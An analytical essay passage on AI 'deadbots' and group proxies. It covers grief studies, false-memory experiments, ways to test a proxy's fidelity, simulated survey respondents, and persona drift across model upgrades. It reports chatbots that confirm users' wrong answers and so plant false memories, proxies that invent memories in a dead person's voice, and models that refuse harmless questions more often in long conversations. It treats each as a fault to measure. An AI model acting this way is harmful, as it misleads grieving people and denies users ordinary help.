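The woman who kept the family's shame from the bot also showed it an old photograph. Speaking as her grandmother, the bot replied that the day had been very windy and that it had told her to wear her scarf, but "you wrapped it all around my neck instead". She had no memory of this and could not decide whether it had happened. She knew how her grandmother spoke, so she would easily have caught a wrong greeting. The scarf story was harder to check because it was affectionate, sounded like her grandmother, and concerned an afternoon she barely remembered.

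### Comfort and dependence

People in both studies said the bots comforted them. One of Li and Lan's interviewees felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the bot felt like being forgiven. "I know it is not real, but it made me feel so better," she said. Another had tried to talk to a friend about her grandfather, but the friend told her to move forward. With a bot, she could talk about him as often as she wanted. The woman with the scarf compared her bot to a crutch.

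Participants also worried about needing the model too much. One in Colorado feared that she would "come to be reliant on the voice", and another person doubted that he would like who he became after months of use. The Colorado participants worried more often about other people, such as a brother who could not stop asking why a death had happened. One user in the Chinese study avoided treating the bot as his friend because he was afraid of being hurt again.

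According to Li and Lan, mistakes helped people keep their distance, because an illogical answer reminded them that they were talking to software. If so, better models may make that distance harder to keep. A model newer than GPT-4 would probably have avoided some of the wrong endearments, and so given users fewer reminders, but it would have had no more information about what the grandmother really thought.

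Neither study can show whether deadbots help people grieve or make grief worse. Nobody measured the participants' grief before and after, or compared them with mourners who had no deadbot. The Colorado participants had all agreed in advance to try one, and each had a single session in which a researcher screened every message. Li and Lan recruited on social media, among people who discuss digital mourning, and included only those who had used a deadbot for a month, which excluded anyone who quit sooner because it upset them. Both studies are also small, and reactions probably differ a good deal between cultures and between, say, losing a grandparent and losing a child.

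### Mnemonic distortion

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that replies like the one about the scarf can damage what survivors know about the dead. Her paper, "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", appeared in Philosophy & Technology in November 2026. In a passage that SmarterArticles quotes, she defines mnemonic distortion as a harm in which generated misrepresentations "become incorporated into our memory of the deceased".

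Her explanation begins with what she calls boundary conflation, in which a deadbot mixes the person's own statements with invented ones in a single voice. She compares it to reading a biography of an author you know well. Because much of the book matches what you know, you are more likely to believe the parts that are new to you. If the biographer invented some of those parts and did not mark them, you have no way to tell which ones.

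Ward thinks three things make this worse. People tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, they regard a source that responds to them as more capable than one that doesn't, and grief can impair their judgement. She doesn't think users are safe even if they want only closeness, not information. Unlike someone looking at a photograph of their father, someone who asks a simulation of him about the day's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought, even if they weren't looking for one.

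Ward argues that a deadbot's distortions come in a form that the user did not write and cannot easily check. She concedes that memory was never a faithful record either. People reconstruct the past whenever they recall it, and a sister's version of a family holiday can replace one's own. People also idealise the dead without any help from technology. Pillay, in *‘The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative’*, quotes someone whose grandfather yelled at his wife all the time but became "the most wonderful man in the world" once he had died.

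That doesn't quite separate a deadbot from a sister, because nobody writes their sister's stories either. The more important difference seems to be who appears to be giving the evidence. When Ana's son tells his sister a story about their mother, she knows that it is his version. She can ask how he knows and remember that he exaggerates. When the proxy tells her the story, it seems to come from Ana, who would have been the best witness, so she has much less reason to doubt it and nobody to question about it.

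Some survivors may not mind if a replica differs from the person who died. University of Helsinki's *Should we fear the deathbots?* suggests that users are unlikely to mistake a replica for the person, and that the real danger is that they will "stop caring about the difference at all". A daughter who knowingly prefers a replica that is kinder than her mother was may be entitled to it. But she will also tell her children about their grandmother, and they will believe her. If the family later wants to check the replica against people's memories of Ana, those will include the daughter's, which the replica may have influenced.

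Ward thinks the risk that deadbots will distort memory depends on their design, so a builder could reduce it by marking which parts of a reply come from the record, or by replaying only recorded words. The Colorado study gives some reason to doubt that gentler measures will be enough. Several participants began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as speaking about their relative. But they were ignoring a difference between two ways of speaking, and nobody has shown that people would also ignore a label saying that a particular sentence had no source.

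### Experiments on false memories

None of the interviewees' memories could be checked, so the best evidence that a chatbot can change what people remember comes from experiments on other subjects. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery. One group then answered questions about it in a survey, another with a scripted chatbot, and a third with a chatbot that ran on a language model. A control group had no interview. Five of the questions were misleading. One implied that the robbers had come by car, although they had arrived on foot. The language model also agreed with people's wrong answers and elaborated on them.

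People who talked to the language model formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as those who took the survey. A week later they still had these memories and were more confident in them than the control group was in its own. The comparison with the survey matters most because both groups were asked the same misleading questions. The extra false memories came from the model confirming what people said, which a deadbot designed to seem loving will also do often.

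Later experiments point the same way. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes work by Pataranutaporn and others in which people read an article and some then discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in small falsehoods. Those who talked to this chatbot formed more false memories than those who read a summary containing false details. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who saw AI-edited versions of images they had already looked at misremembered the originals more often. The effect was largest when the team had turned the edited images into short videos, which is relevant to anyone planning to give a deadbot a moving face.

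In those studies the researchers planted the errors on purpose, but ordinary software can introduce them on its own. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, who asked two consumer AI systems to summarise short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out that the car had hit anyone. When people read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory of the clip shifted towards the text.

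These experiments all concern strangers' cars and robberies, which participants watched once and had no stake in. A daughter has forty years of memories of her mother, which may protect her from a false claim about what her mother was like but would protect her less from one about a single afternoon. Unlike the participants, she may also want the claim to be true. The experiments therefore show that conversation with a language model can plant false memories, but not how often deadbots do it. A better study would have survivors write down what they remember before they first use a deadbot, and again some months later.

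### Is there a fact about what she would say?

The scarf story is either true or false, because the afternoon in the photograph took place. It is less clear that there is a right answer when Ana's granddaughter asks how Ana would vote on this year's pay offer. One interviewee in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* voiced a similar doubt, worrying that AI "might not truly represent the deceased's free will". Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe (2026), in *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*, also treat how far a deadbot can be aligned with one person's values and preferences as an open question.

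Whether we can tell if a model of a dead person is right depends on the question. Suppose Ana had said for years that she would accept any pay offer above inflation, and the current offer is above inflation. Then we can be as sure as we can be about anybody that she would have voted yes. Now suppose instead that she never mentioned pay offers, but would have said no without hesitation if someone had described this one to her in her last week. Then there was a fact about her view, but it was lost when she died. The model may get it right or wrong, but nobody will find out which.

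But Ana might not have had a view. She might have had to make up her mind, and her decision might have depended on whether her granddaughter or an old colleague called first. Even in her own test, she changed one in five answers within two weeks.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe such a case. On David Lewis's account, "if Ana were alive, she would vote yes" is true only if she votes yes in all the possible situations where she is alive that otherwise differ least from the real one. If she votes yes in some of these and no in others, "she would vote yes" and "she would vote no" are both false, and it is true only that she might do either. Robert Stalnaker held that both sentences are then neither true nor false. An older tradition, going back to the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, holds that there is always a fact about what a free person would have done and that God knows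 it, but a builder has no access to that fact.

On Lewis's view or Stalnaker's, then, some of the questions people most want to ask a proxy have no correct answer, so neither a better model nor another hundred hours of interviews would help.

The proxy might still be able to give a probability. If Ana votes yes in most of the relevant situations, it could report that she leaned that way. Asking the proxy the same question a hundred times would not measure this leaning. Kozlovski and colleagues point out that systems built on language models do not always produce the same output, and 70 yeses out of 100 would reflect the model's uncertainty and the settings it runs on rather than Ana's uncertainty. If her record contains nothing on the subject, the proxy may give the same answer all hundred times just because most nurses like higher pay.

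Varying the question is more informative. The builder can swap the order of the options or have the proxy reply to the son instead of the granddaughter. If such changes reverse the answer, the proxy should not give one. Consistent answers prove much less, because a stereotype can also produce them.

A builder usually cannot tell whether Ana kept a view to herself until she died or never formed one. The same rule should therefore cover both cases, and the proxy should not give a verdict as Ana. It could tell the granddaughter that Ana never discussed this offer and show her what Ana said about nurses and strikes in her last interview, with the date. The granddaughter can then imagine Ana's answer for herself. This reply is colder than "I'd vote for it, love," and some people will dislike it, as one man in Colorado disliked hearing from a "representative" of his grandfather.

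### Which of these did Ana write?

Relatives are good judges of style, so it makes sense to test whether they can tell the proxy's writing from the real person's without being told which is which. Suppose the builder kept 100 of Ana's real replies out of the record, and the proxy answers the same messages. Five relatives each see 20 pairs of replies and pick the one they think Ana wrote in each pair. Nobody judges a pair containing a reply they received from Ana, in case they remember it. Together, they pick Ana's reply 58 times out of 100.

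If the relatives were all guessing, they would be right about 50 times out of 100, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. They were right 58 times, which is 1.6 standard errors higher. Guessing would produce 58 or more about one time in fifteen, so this is only weak evidence that they can tell Ana from her proxy.

With 100 pairs, a score of 58 fits any true rate from about 48% to 68%. The relatives may be guessing, or they may be right two times out of three, so the result does not support a claim by the builder that even her family cannot tell the difference. Showing that the two styles are practically the same would take far more pairs. If the relatives judged 400 and got exactly half right, the family could conclude that the true rate was probably between 45% and 55%.

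The total can also obscure the fact that one relative can tell the difference. Suppose Ana's daughter was right on 17 of her 20 pairs, and the other four relatives were right on 41 of their 80, about what they would get by guessing. Someone guessing would get 17 or more of 20 right only about once in 780 attempts, and even the best of five guessers would rarely do so well. The daughter has probably noticed something, perhaps that her mother never used an exclamation mark. The builder should ask her what she noticed, then test her again on new pairs.

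None of this measures Ana's opinions. Most of her messages are about lifts and shopping, and two replies about when to arrive for lunch can be equally convincing whatever the writers think about strikes. A proxy with her punctuation and a stranger's politics could score a perfect 50. The tuned proxy that would not walk out "while there's a patient in the bed, love" might do very well even though Ana had changed her mind, while an accurate third-person summary of her views would lose every time.

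A variation on the test shows whether the relatives prefer a nicer Ana. The builder takes 40 of her sharper replies and has someone rewrite each one more kindly. The relatives again try to pick the one she wrote. If they choose the kind version 27 times, a result that high would come from guessing about one time in fifty, so they remember her as softer than she was in her writing. Their approval of the proxy would then be poor evidence that it is faithful to her, and possibly evidence that it isn't.

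### Letters the builder has not seen

The best evidence for judging a model's account of a dead person's opinions is something the person wrote that the builder never saw. Suppose a cousin finds 60 of Ana's letters. Before the builder reads any of them, someone else withholds half and turns what Ana says in those into 80 questions, such as whether she approved of her brother's second marriage. The proxy must answer each question as of the letter's date, because Ana may have changed her mind later. The base model, given only a few facts about her, answers the same questions.

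| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's proxy | 33 | 11 | 36 |
| Base model with a few facts | 41 | 39 | 0 |

The proxy is right on 75% of the questions it answers and the base model on 51%, but this comparison favors the proxy because it could skip the hard questions. A fair comparison uses only the 44 questions the proxy answered. The proxy got 33 of those right, so if the base model got 27 right, Ana's record added six correct answers.

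Letters have limits too. Ana wrote these to one cousin and chose what to tell her, and they don't cover events after her death. They also work as a test only once. Afterwards the family may well want to add them to the record, if the permission Ana gave extends to letters.

### Witnesses who have not compared notes

Where there are no letters, the family has to rely on memory. They should collect people's memories before anyone starts to use the proxy because, as Ward says, a witness who has talked to it for six months may be repeating what it told her. Ana's daughter and son, a friend from the ward and a neighbour could each write down separately what they remember Ana saying on twenty subjects and how they know. Someone could then compare the proxy's answers with these accounts.

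Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when each learned of the matter independently. If both children believe that Ana never forgave her sister because their father told them so, their two accounts count as one piece of evidence. Witnesses can also disagree without any of them being wrong, since Ana may have complained about the hospital to her friend and defended it to her son. A proxy that gives everybody the same opinion of the hospital would then be less faithful to her than the witnesses' contradictory accounts.

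Later, when they read the proxy's replies, it is better to ask them which sentence she would not have said, and why they think so, than to ask "Does this sound like her?"

### Tracing claims and counting refusals

The builder can count some failures even if nobody knows what the dead person thought. With the family's agreement, the builder samples the proxy's real conversations and breaks each reply into claims. The scarf story contains at least three: that it was windy, that the grandmother told her granddaughter to wear the scarf, and that the girl wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. Someone then looks for each claim in the record. A claim may rest on the source's own words, on a survivor's description, on an inference from one of these, or on nothing.

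A claim with no support in the record, such as that a particular day was windy, may still be true. But the proxy had no grounds for presenting it as a memory, and the family can ask how many of every hundred claims it makes are unsupported. Claims that rest only on a survivor's description should be counted separately, because an idealised description would otherwise pass as good evidence. If a son wrote that his mother never lost her temper, the record would support the proxy's claim that she was patient, even if he was idealising her.

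A proxy that declines every question never invents anything, so a test of refusals needs to include questions the proxy should answer as well as questions it should decline. The builder can write 50 questions that the record answers and 50 on which two people, working separately, agree that it contains nothing. Suppose Ana's proxy declines 6 of the first 50 and answers 18 of the second. The 6 refusals are a nuisance, because her family could have had those answers. The 18 answers are more serious, because each is an opinion or a memory in Ana's voice that she did not supply, and her relatives would have no reason to think it different from the rest. The builder can raise the minimum retrieval score and run both sets again until the family accepts the balance between unnecessary refusals and invented answers.

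## Testing a model that speaks for a group

Ana's proxy has one person's answers to match, even if some were lost when she died, but a community has no single answer because its members disagree. Suppose a ministry wants to build a road along the river whose bends the elder named in 1974. Of the 1,000 adults among her people today, 600 would accept the road and 400 would not. The ministry consults a model of the community instead of asking its members.

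To test the model, someone has it answer as each of the 1,000 adults and compares its answers with what those people think. A model that always answers yes is right for 600 of them and scores 60%. All 400 mistakes are about opponents of the road, so an official who reads the model's answers will conclude that nobody objects.

A faithful proxy has to reproduce the spread of views, including those of minorities within the group. In this case, 200 of the adults live beside the river, near a burial ground, and 180 of them oppose the road. Only 220 of the other 800 adults oppose it.

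### Measuring the spread

When testers score a model by how many members it matches, it can score higher by leaving the minority out. Suppose 600 of a group's 1,000 members would answer yes to a question and the rest would answer no. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of them. A model that answers yes for 600 members picked at random and no for the rest gets the split exactly right, but it matches only 52% of members on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Testers therefore need other measures as well.

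- **Distance between distributions** = ½ × the sum of the gaps between the model's share and the real share for each answer. For the model that always answers yes, this is ½ × (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no overlap score 1.
- **Variance ratio** = the variance of the model's answers ÷ the variance of the members' answers. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is the share of yes multiplied by the share of no, so the members' variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always answers yes has a variance of 0 and a ratio of 0.
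- **Accuracy by subgroup** = the members of a subgroup whose answers the model matches ÷ the size of the subgroup. The model that always answers yes matches 20 of the 200 river residents, or 10%, and 580 of the other 800, or 72.5%.

A model with a variance ratio of 1 can still reverse the result, as it would with 400 yeses and 600 noes. Of the two other models added to the table, one answers no for everyone by the river and yes for everyone else. The other gives each subgroup its real split but picks at random who gets which answer.

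| The model's answers | Members matched | River residents matched | Distance, everyone | Distance, river residents | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 60% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 60% yes at random | 52% | 42% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No by the river, yes elsewhere | 76% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Each subgroup's real split | 64.5% | 82% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model that goes by address matches the most people's opinions, because where someone lives is a good clue to what they think. But it leaves out the views of the 20 river residents who want the road and the 220 people elsewhere who don't. The last model is wrong about more individuals but would serve the ministry better, because it gets the balance of opinion right in both places.

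### Early hopes and early doubts

Researchers first became interested in simulated groups as a cheap substitute for surveys. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) proposed "silicon sampling", in which a language model reads a first-person backstory for each imagined respondent and then answers survey questions. The researchers thought that a language model contained many biases, each belonging to some part of the population, and that a suitable backstory would bring out the matching bias. They called this property algorithmic fidelity and reported strong evidence for it in GPT-3, using American data.

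*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 US demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers steered the models towards a particular group. The groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly included people over 65 and widowed people. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT adopt the personas of real survey respondents and found that its answers varied much less than the respondents' own.

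### Groups as outsiders see them

A model that gets the spread of opinion right can still describe the group as an outsider would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants*, with 3,200 people and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They collected free-text answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them. They also told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of someone with each identity, took 100 answers for each question, and measured whether these were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations.

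One question was what it is like to be, for example, a non-binary person in America today. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On political questions, the effect remained for the first two groups but was weaker for White people. The effect disappeared in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answer.

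One model, asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, began by saying it could not "visually observe the nuances" of the border with Mexico. A sighted person might well imagine that blindness shapes opinions on border policy this way.

The models' answers were also less varied than those of real members on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. Models playing non-binary people often described others ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used the same ones. One real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated".

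The researchers tried two remedies. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", often brought its answers closer to those of group members, though not all the way. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, turned the answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's answers.

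### One answer, many times

These models are old, but newer studies have found related faults. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show how a real model can behave like the one that always answers yes. They told GPT-4o to choose between two options, picking the first 70% of the time. It picked the first option all 200 times they asked. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

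The same thing happened with opinion polls. For 57% of persona-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Combining the answers of 100 personas gave an average distance of 0.46 from the real poll results. Asking the model once for the whole distribution, without personas, cut this to 0.22. A ministry would therefore do better to ask a model how opinion is divided than to have it answer as a thousand residents, although 0.22 is still a large error.

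### Flattened or exaggerated?

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured how strongly identity predicts opinion in real people and in four models. The measure is the variation between groups divided by the total variation. In the road example, address explains 26% of the variation among the members, but all of it in the model that answers no for members by the river and yes for the others. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

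The team also compared the models with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model only tied it. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time and no model passed 28%. A company that used the models to find the group keenest on something would have picked the wrong group at least half the time.

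Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite distortion: models made groups look too alike, especially groups defined by religion or ethnic origin. They gave 14 models the demographic details of real survey respondents and eight of each person's earlier answers. The models preserved group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. In another test, the researchers paired each person's answers with a stranger's demographic details. Group differences in the models' responses mostly followed the stranger's details, which suggests that the models relied more on demographics than on the person's own answers.

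A model that always gives each group's majority answer can produce both distortions. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, the model turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the real figures are 90% and 60%, it turns a 30-point gap into none. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang, Shan and Ku averaged the probabilities the models gave to every answer, and the groups still came out too alike.

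The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built digital twins of the members of its survey panel from their demographic profiles and earlier answers. Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially many errors about Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins also exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

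*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the direction of the models' errors depends on the topic. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

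### The Dutch household panel

The most encouraging recent results come from a long-running Dutch panel study that surveys the same households repeatedly. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built models of panel members from their background and their answers before 2023, then tested the models on later answers, using 500 people for each of two tasks.

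When predicting answers to the panel's main questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers without any personal information and 53.1% with a profile and relevant earlier answers. The distribution of its answers improved much more. Its distance from the panel's distribution fell from 0.530 to 0.306, where 0 means the two are identical.

Accuracy was similar for men and women, across age groups and across types of household. This doesn't contradict Ratto's results, because the Dutch comparison did not divide people by income or ethnicity. Accuracy depended more on how common a person's pattern of answers was. The models did worst with people whose answers were unusual, whatever their demographic group, so a minority within a group could be misrepresented even if the group's average looked right.

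Jia and colleagues also clustered the real people by their answers, and did the same for their models. The two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common. In *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*, Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in simulated answers to an American flu survey. The overall share of respondents giving each answer was roughly right, but beliefs and behaviour were not related within each simulated person the way they are in real people.

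This matters when a decision affects people who hold a particular combination of views. Suppose half of a community wants a clinic and half opposes a road. The people who want the clinic may be the same people who oppose the road, or they may be the other half. A model can report both totals correctly and still mislead a ministry that plans to offer the clinic in exchange for accepting the road.

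### Why more of the same text does not help

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson say models portray groups as outsiders see them because of the training text. Web pages seldom include their author's identity, and when a text names a group, an outsider may well have written it. White Americans rarely mention being White, so other people write much of the text that describes them as White. Other people also often write about people with impaired vision, who have less power than White Americans to correct the result.

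Missionaries, officials, journalists and anthropologists probably wrote much of the written record about the elder's people. If outsiders wrote 90% of the texts about them, collecting ten times as many texts in the same way would leave that share unchanged, and the model would learn the outsiders' picture in more detail. More web text would also add little from communities that pass on their knowledge by speech, or from the 37% of the world's population that has never used the internet, according to a figure the researchers cite.

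Larger models have not solved the problem. Chen and colleagues found that their most capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. Asking a model for a distribution of answers can correct its tendency to repeat one answer, but that distribution still comes from the same record.

Answers from members themselves are more useful, as the Dutch results suggest. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that further training on an earlier round of a survey helped a model predict which questions would divide people most, though the model still underestimated how much they would disagree. Without that training, simulated respondents predicted that Black people would keep their windows open for less time than White people, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. However, a builder has to ask members for their answers, and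 under the CARE principles an Indigenous community would decide whether to provide them.

### Is an imperfect proxy better than silence?

Defenders of group proxies can point out that officials often decide without consulting anybody. Surveys are slow and expensive. Marciaga and colleagues put the cost of one round of their flu survey at up to tens of thousands of dollars, which limits how many people from small groups they can include. If the ministry must choose a route by Friday, a model's output may be the only source it has that mentions the burial ground. Taking part can also hurt people, for instance when the questions are about violence they have lived through. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that simulation may be justifiable in such cases, or where it supplements real participants.

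This defence is convincing when the model is used to suggest questions. An official who reads that some residents may object because of graves can telephone the community and ask. The suggestion is useful even if the model cannot estimate how many people object, and checking a false one takes little more than a telephone call.

The case for using a model is much weaker when the model supplies the answer. An official who knows they have no information about a community's views may feel obliged to ask. A report that 60% of residents accept a proposed road, with quotations from simulated residents, gives the official a reason not to, and the model then replaces a consultation that might otherwise have happened. Ratto's results also show that a model's account of a group can be worse than having no information specific to that group.

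*Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes how simulated focus groups are already pitched to political campaigns as a way to get inside voters' heads without talking to a single voter. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson quote a warning that once prediction is easy, letting people decide for themselves "will feel increasingly costly". They also give older examples of what substitutes can miss. Researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, and relatives speaking for autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when autistic people themselves wanted accommodation and less stigma.

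Whether a proxy is better than silence depends on whether silence was the alternative. It was for the citizens of Pompeii, but the elder's people are alive and the ministry could ask them. If Friday is too soon, the ministry could move the deadline, since a road is hard to remove once built.

### What community members can test

Members can detect faults that no survey score would reveal. For example, they could repeat the comparison between insiders and outsiders on a small scale. Testers from the group would read 60 short statements about the road without knowing who wrote them. Members would write 20, outsiders imitating members would write 20, and the model would generate 20. Suppose the testers think one of their own people might say 17 of the members' statements, 6 of the outsiders' and 7 of the model's. The model then sounds much more like an outsider than a member.

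Testers can also explain what is wrong and which views are missing. They may notice that the model's answers for opponents of the road mention noise and traffic but never the graves. The model could produce the right share of opponents and still mislead the ministry about what would satisfy them. Cooper and colleagues warn against using benchmark accuracy to measure how useful a language tool is to a community. Members may decide that a model with good scores does nothing they need.

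However, a small panel cannot establish how opinion divides. If a fifth of the adults live by the river, a random panel of twelve has about one chance in fifteen of including none of them (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). A view held by 5% of the community would be missing from the panel more than half the time. Volunteer panels are usually even less representative, since people with free time and an interest in the project are more likely to join.

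Majority approval is also poor evidence that a proxy represents everyone. If all 1,000 adults voted on whether the model that always answers yes speaks for them, 600 might say it does and 400 that it doesn't. The builder should therefore report each subgroup's verdict separately and let members say which subgroups matter, because a ministry's categories may not include "people with relatives buried by the river". People who take part in a test are not giving the model permission to speak for anyone.

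To check the model's figures, the builder needs real answers from a random sample. With a sample of 100 adults, the estimated share who accept the road would usually be within about ten percentage points of the true share. The sample would include only about 20 river residents, so the builder would have to survey more of them separately. By then the ministry would have a direct answer about the road and would no longer need the model's.

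The survey could still show whether the model is worth consulting on similar questions, but good results on one subject are weak evidence about another. The Dutch models came closest to real opinion on family, politics and religion, and did worse on leisure, personality and social lives. If the ministry next wants to know where to put a clinic, it will need members to answer at least some questions about clinics before it can judge the model's answers.

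## Detecting drift after release

Drift is a growing gap between a proxy and its source after release, and it can come from a change in either one. A ministry that tests its model of a community in March may be consulting a different model by September, even if nobody at the ministry has changed a setting. Ana's proxy matched 138 of her 200 answers when the builder finished it, but her family cannot assume it still does. Ana has died and cannot change her mind, so any drift in her case comes from the proxy or from what people ask it.

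Nobody has published a measurement of drift in a deadbot. Researchers have measured it in office assistants, simulated students, fictional characters and simulated survey respondents, so a builder has to reason from those studies.

### When the supplier replaces the base model

Many builders rent their base model from a company that releases new versions and eventually retires the old ones. A builder who switches versions loads Ana's record and instructions into the new one. Her messages are the same, but the new model assigns different probabilities to each next word, so it may answer differently. The differences will probably be largest on subjects she barely mentioned, where the base model supplies most of the answer.

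Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested such a replacement in 5,760 runs (*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, 2026). They gave three downloadable models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three "memories" of resisting pressure. Each model then faced 96 workplace dilemmas and had to defend its decision when challenged. They also ran each model twice with nothing changed, and the results differed by less than one percentage point.

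Google's Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed how often the assistant followed the rules by 2.5 percentage points, and switching between Gemma and GLM changed it by 3.3. Both changes were larger than those between repeats, but they were small, and the 2.5-point one was barely statistically significant. Switching between DeepSeek and GLM made no detectable difference. When the team asked the models beforehand whether they would follow the rules, all three gave a strong commitment in every run, so asking a proxy whether it is still faithful to Ana is a useless check. Telling the models that their identity had survived an update also made no detectable difference.

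A newer model may also be worse at imitating people. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models answer a 68-question survey as 100 real Lithuanian employees, using eleven facts about each. They scored how closely the answers as a whole resembled the real ones, and compared successive releases in ten product lines. The newest release scored lower than an earlier one in eight lines, and in five of those the drop was larger than chance would explain. No line improved by more than chance would explain. Successive releases of Anthropic's Opus scored 0.79, 0.74 and 0.61 out of 1, although most of the drop came from the least stable part of the score. The newer models' answers also varied less, possibly because their developers trained them to favour moderate answers.

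These scores describe a group, so the same upgrade might still improve a proxy of one person with a long record. The builder can find out only by testing each version, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend.

An upgrade can also affect how well the proxy uses the record. If the old model summarised Ana's interviews, the new one has to work from another model's notes. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models answer questions about 48 invented histories from their own notes and from each other's. Exchanging notes raised accuracy by 9.9 points in one direction and lowered it by 13.3 in the other, probably because one model wrote fuller notes. Repairing the notes without the original histories did not restore 90% of normal accuracy in any of the 48 cases. Repairing them with the originals did so in 34 of 48 cases, in one of the two directions.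 Ana's builder should therefore keep her full transcripts and messages even if the proxy only uses a summary.

Retrieval can also suffer when the model that converts passages into lists of numbers changes, because lists from different versions are not comparable. The software may mix them without reporting an error. In the same study, reconverting only half the passages with a better version of the model raised accuracy by 5.0 points, while reconverting all of them raised it by 11.9.

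### Losing character in a long conversation

A proxy can also drift within a single conversation. The model generates each reply from the builder's instructions, Ana's record and the conversation so far. As the conversation grows, the record becomes a smaller share of that text, and many researchers suspect that the model gives it less weight. Developers also train models to be agreeable, which may gradually make a proxy for a blunt person less blunt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that researchers in 2024 found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation.

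*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Over time, the models showed less knowledge of their characters, matched their style less well and became less consistent. Their personalities also moved towards the ones they show when they have no character to play. The models lost their characters faster in conversations about recipes and travel plans than in interviews about the characters. All the conversations fitted well within the models' input limits, so the models still had their original instructions. As the interviews went on, the models also refused harmless questions more often.

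*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured a larger decline. Four recent models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. The same models also rated the symptoms visible in each stretch of conversation from 0 to 54, without seeing the instructions. The table compares some of the corrections the team tried.

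| Correction during the conversation | First rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Full description of the student, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Instructions naming the behaviour that had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Every correction slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Some of the decline may come from the subject of the conversation, since a student discussing the weekend has fewer chances to describe losing track of a lesson. An earlier experiment by the same group supports this. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found that drift shrank by up to 97% when scripted questions kept returning to lessons, group work and homework. Ana's proxy may likewise drift less when her granddaughter asks about her life than when it helps with a recipe.

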